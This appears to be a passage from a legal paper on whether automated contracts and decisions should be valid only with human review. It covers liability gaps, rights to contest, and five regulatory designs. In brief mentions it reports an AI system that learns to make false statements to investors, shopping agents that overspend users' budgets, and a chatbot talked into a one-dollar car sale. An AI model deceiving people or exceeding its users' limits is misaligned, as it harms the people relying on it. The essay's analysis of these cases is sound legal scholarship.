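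Defenders of the argument can reply that such a general intention is hardly an intention to make this contract. Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, thinks that vague instructions to an algorithm cannot show the intention that a contractual promise requires. The firm describes a customer who persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept one dollar for a new car. It also cites a study in which shopping agents, about 10 per cent of the time, paid substantially more for a phone than the user's maximum budget. It seems strained to say that the dealer or the phone buyers intended those results.

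But this reply works only for surprising acts. The customer must have known that one dollar was not a serious price, so the rules on mistakes and unexpected actions could release the dealer without voiding ordinary automated sales. The first premise is also doubtful for contracts, because the objective test holds people to what they appear to intend. The argument is stronger for official powers that require someone to reach a state of mind, as in *Pintarich*.

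### Whether someone must answer for the act

1. Anyone whom a legal act binds or harms should be able to hold somebody responsible for it.
2. If no person took part, there may be nobody responsible.
3. If acts have no effect without a person, somebody will be responsible for every act that has effect.

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, supports the second premise. It proposes no reforms, but gives examples of possible "liability gaps". In one, a household robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can discover why. Some risk of injury was foreseeable, but if the companies behind the robot took every reasonable precaution, they may not be liable in negligence. In another, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements win more business. It is a crime to make such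 statements knowingly or recklessly to induce an investment, but nobody at the company knew about them, and recklessness may be hard to prove.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, is more confident about private law. It concluded in July that existing rules, such as those on contract, negligence and product liability, can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The counterargument is that these rules are of little use to victims who cannot prove their case. The Law Gazette reported that the same group expects possible gaps over causation when autonomous systems make decisions. The Law Commission adds that victims may need expensive experts, as well as technical details that the developer protects as trade secrets.

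These are serious problems, but a validity rule would not solve them. Declaring a contract void does not compensate an injured child. Involving a person also does not guarantee an explanation. In *State v Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge relied partly on a commercial risk score to sentence a man. The developer kept its method secret, so the man could not find out how the score worked, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

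In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, suggest basing accountability more on who delegated authority to the system than on whether a person is nominally in the loop. An organisation that lets an AI agent act without prior review would have to define the agent's authority in advance. If several organisations are involved, they would have to agree who is responsible for what. Artzt and deVadoss would still require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about essential interests such as jobs, housing and health care.

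Part of their reasoning concerns chains of agents, in which one agent might miscount a factory's stock, a second choose a supplier and a third place the order. An employee who approves only the last step sees an ordinary order and has no reason to question it. But someone at the firm decided to delegate, even if nobody reviewed the order. Relying on that decision seems the best answer to the second premise, and it doesn't affect the supplier's contract.

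### Whether people deserve a human judge

1. A person with important interests at stake deserves to have someone consider her as an individual and understand what she says.
2. A machine cannot do this.
3. A decision that no person made therefore wrongs her, even if it is correct.
4. The law should not give effect to a decision that wrongs her in this way.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) defend something close to the second premise. They criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement, arguing that judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

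Huq doubts that people always find a human decision more respectful. A welfare applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who rushes her case or dislikes her, and she might well prefer to fill in an impersonal form on a screen. He also doubts that machines are worse at treating people as individuals, since a program can take account of personal details while an official relies on generalisations.

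He accepts a narrower objection, which is that statistical evidence can support a prediction but is a poor basis for penalising past conduct, because the penalty does not deter. If a tax office fined people because others in their trade usually under-report, honest and dishonest taxpayers would pay the same amount, and the fine would give nobody a reason to be honest. But a human official could rely on the same statistics, so the solution is to require better evidence rather than a human signature.

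Huq's point about humiliation shows that people have different preferences, which is a reason to let each applicant choose whether to use the screen or ask for a hearing. He also dismisses mercy too quickly, calling it a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it. The taxpayer in case 3 who missed the filing date because she was in hospital may have no right to a waiver, but she has a right to have the office consider her request. Huq himself thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or normative component, which would rule them out for many decisions about hardship.

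In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed both to ensure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. He would use other legal mechanisms to foster human agency, which a focus on humans in the loop can no longer achieve alone. The fourth premise has the same weakness, because a person who wants to be heard gains little from having the decision declared void unless somebody then listens to her.

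### Whether a person would catch the mistakes

1. Machines make some mistakes that a person with further information would notice.
2. Deployers will not pay for enough review unless the effect of the act depends on it.
3. A validity rule would therefore reduce the number of wrong decisions.

Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into the result.

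Huq objects that one person's case is a poor guide to a whole system, because human reviewers also introduce mistakes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple formula. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made predictions less accurate overall. He thinks letting only disappointed people appeal does not solve the problem, because wealth and education may determine who appeals, and some people with bad claims will win.

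He would therefore improve the system for everyone. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would at least require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's usual standards.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. One reason to combine them, given in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, is that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many people. Huq's evidence is also weaker for cases like Catherine Taylor's. A probation officer who distrusts a score mostly substitutes her own judgement for it, whereas an applicant who proves that a record is not hers supplies a fact the system lacked.

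The experiments on reviewers give mixed results, so the conclusion may be true for only some systems. Even where it is true, a right to contest decisions allows the mistake to be corrected while every uncontested decision remains valid.

### What the other side can rely on

The case against a validity rule begins with the people who receive automated acts.

1. A supplier has to decide whether to ship goods on the basis of the order it received.
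2. It usually cannot see whether a person at the buyer's firm reviewed the order.
3. A validity rule would therefore make the supplier bear a risk that it cannot assess and the buyer controls.

Supporters of a human requirement could make the review visible by having the buyer attach a statement that a named employee approved the order. The law would then have to decide what happens if the statement is false. If the order is still valid, validity depends on the statement rather than the review. If the order is void, the supplier still cannot tell whether an order is valid when it receives one, and the false statement will have misled it into trusting the order.

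This argument is strong for contracts, and for permits or awards on which someone has acted. It is weak for refusals, because the bank in case 2 knows whether anyone read the application and nobody ships goods in reliance on a loan refusal.

### Two sets of contract rules

1. A validity rule for automated contracts would require courts to separate them from other contracts.
2. The line is unclear, since a clerk may click through an order that a program prepared.
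3. The same bargain could then be valid or void depending on facts that have nothing to do with its terms.

Differences between countries would make this worse. Kern notes that the United Arab Emirates gives "modern technological means" of trading legal capacity and holds the business owner accountable for their actions. Two countries that recognise machine-made contracts may still treat an unexpected order differently. If a third required human review, a firm trading in all three would need to know which law applied to each order and whether a person had read it.

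Contract law already has many special rules, which is a fair objection to this argument. Sales of land must often be in writing, and consumers have rights that companies lack. But both sides normally know whether a contract is for land, whereas only one side knows whether an employee reviewed the order. This argument therefore depends largely on the previous one. Requiring a human for a category that everyone can recognise, such as dismissing an employee, would add a special rule but little uncertainty about when it applies.

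### Escaping through one's own neglect

1. If an unreviewed contract is void, either side can rely on that.
2. The deployer decides whether to review its orders, and keeps the records.
3. It can therefore wait to see whether a contract is profitable before revealing that nobody reviewed it.

Skipping the review would give the manufacturer a free option to cancel. In the earlier example, the market price halves after it orders 500 valves. If it had agreed to pay €90 each, it could save €22,500 by proving that it had skipped the review and buying elsewhere. If the price had doubled, it would have kept quiet and taken delivery.

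Letting only the other party rely on the missing review solves the problem when one side is a person, but not when both sides are firms using machines. Each firm could then complain that nobody at the other had reviewed the deal, so whichever regretted the bargain could escape it. A legislature that chose this solution would have to restrict the protection, for example to individuals, and companies would then deal with each other as if there were no human requirement.

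### The signature that nobody thinks about

1. If validity depends on a person, people need a quick way to prove that one took part.
2. The cheapest proof is a signature or a click.
3. Deployers will therefore collect signatures without necessarily paying for the judgement behind them.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits shows how this can happen. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes an AI tool that would analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign and issue the decision if they agreed with it, or revise it if they didn't, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy. Signing would therefore be much easier than disagreeing, even though the referee would have full power to disagree.

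Judges can respond by checking whether the person who signed a decision actually reviewed it, as the Amsterdam appeal judges did when Uber dismissed drivers. This is feasible for a few dismissals, but if courts applied the same test to millions of tax notices, the validity of each one could depend on how long an official spent reading it. A regulator that can compare thousands of reviews is better placed than a judge with one file to check whether the reviewers exercised any judgement.

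### Five designs

The arguments so far support different rules for different acts. A legislature could choose among five designs, and could combine some of them:

1. No human requirement. Automated acts are valid on the same terms as others.
2. Fines. The deployer must provide human oversight and pays a fine if it does not, but the act remains valid.
3. A right to set aside. Someone subject to another's decision can have it annulled within a fixed period because no person made it. The deployer cannot. Two firms that trade with each other have no such right, because neither decides the other's case.
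4. Human review on request. The act stands unless a reviewer changes it.
5. Nullity. The act has no effect without a person, and anyone may rely on that.

The table applies each design to the four cases, assuming that nobody reviewed the act and no other human requirement applies.

| Design | Case 1: order for valves | Case 2: loan refusal | Case 3: tax notice | Case 4: unread award | Where it fails |
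|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human requirement | Supplier gains a firm sale; manufacturer bears the risk of a bad order | Bank saves staff costs; applicant bears a wrong refusal | Tax office saves staff costs; taxpayer has to find the errors | Winner keeps the award; loser never gets the judgement it paid for | When the deployer loses little from its mistakes |
| Fines | Supplier keeps the sale; manufacturer pays for oversight or a fine | Later applicants may gain; bank pays; this applicant still has no loan | Later taxpayers may gain; public funds pay; this notice stands | Later parties may gain; arbitrator pays; loser is still bound | When someone needs a remedy for a past decision |
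| Right to set aside | Sale stands, so the result is the same as with no requirement | Applicant gains a fresh decision; bank pays for it | Taxpayer gains a fresh assessment; office bears the delay | Loser gains a new hearing; both sides may pay for it | When people do not know, or cannot prove, that nobody looked |
| Review on request | Supplier gains little, since it wants payment and not a review | Applicants who ask may gain; bank pays for reviewers | Taxpayers who ask may gain; office pays for reviewers | Loser gains little if the same arbitrator reviews the award; winner waits | When people do not ask, or the harm is irreversible |
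| Nullity | Whichever firm regrets the deal gains; the other bears the loss | Applicant gains a fresh decision at most; bank pays for it | Even taxpayers with correct notices gain; the public bears late or lost revenue | Loser gains; winner has to start again | When someone has relied on the act |

Requiring a human in the loop for the order in case 1 adds cost without helping the supplier. Fines make sense only if the purchasing system could harm people outside the contract.

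In case 2, annulment and review both lead to a fresh decision at most, so the details of the review matter more than whether the refusal is valid. Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest along two axes, from precise rules to open standards and from procedure to substance. A rule might give the bank 14 days to answer, while a standard might require a "timely" answer. A procedural right gives the applicant a reviewer, and a substantive right also determines which errors the reviewer must correct, such as someone else's debt recorded as the applicant's.

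Huq points out a limit that neither axis removes. If the bank refuses everyone with two unpaid bills, a reviewer who must apply the same rule can only check whether the applicant really has two unpaid bills. The applicant may need a reviewer who is allowed to depart from the rule, or a better rule.

A right to set aside fits the tax notice better than nullity does, because people who receive correct notices have little reason to use it and the deadline limits the uncertainty. Its practical weakness is that courts may struggle to review automated decisions. The Law Commission considers judicial review, the usual way to challenge an official decision in England and Wales, "not well-suited" to scrutinising them, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. The Commission is now examining whether public bodies' automated decisions need new legislation.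 In its 2025 paper, it noted that an official must consider relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones. A court can ask an official whether an applicant's hair colour influenced a visa decision, but it may be unable to establish whether it influenced an AI system's decision.

The right to set aside is also the best of the five for the unread award, and close to what arbitration law already provides.

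Nullity looks worst in most of the table, but it has an advantage that individual cases do not show. If every act needs a person, an authority can perform only as many acts as it has people for. Huq recognises that a human requirement slows the use of state power, and suggests that this could justify keeping a person involved in lethal drone strikes. A similar argument applies to raising debts against welfare recipients, as in Robodebt. But the requirement would also slow the payment of benefits, so a legislature would have to apply it only to acts that burden people.

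### What evidence could settle

Shany (2023) studies how lawmakers have justified new human rights and applies the result to a right to a human decision. He identifies three kinds of justification: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Evidence bears on each of them differently, which helps explain why this debate is hard to resolve.

Whether a correct decision can wrong someone merely because no person made it is a moral question. If a tax office proved that its system made fewer mistakes than its officials did for every group of taxpayers, Huq's position would be stronger, but someone who believes the state owes each taxpayer a human hearing could accept the proof and still disagree. People may also disagree about how many wrongly approved loans are acceptable to prevent one wrong refusal, or how much efficiency to give up to restrain an authority's power.

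The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. Surveys could measure that change, but they could not settle the moral question of whether a minority who still wanted a human to decide was mistaken.

Researchers could test much of the rest, including whether a particular kind of reviewer reduces errors, whether fines improve oversight, and whether firms try to escape contracts by pointing to missing reviews. They know less about what people need to challenge a decision. Yurrita (2025) explored this for public-sector AI through 21 interviews, which can identify needs but not show how common they are.

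A regulator could also test the main assumption behind review on request, that the people who ask are the ones with something to correct. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 loan applicants. If 100 people ask for review and only ten of them were wrongly refused, even a perfect reviewer leaves 40 mistakes in place. The bank's complaint records would not reveal those 40, so the regulator would have to look for them by re-examining a random sample of unchallenged refusals.
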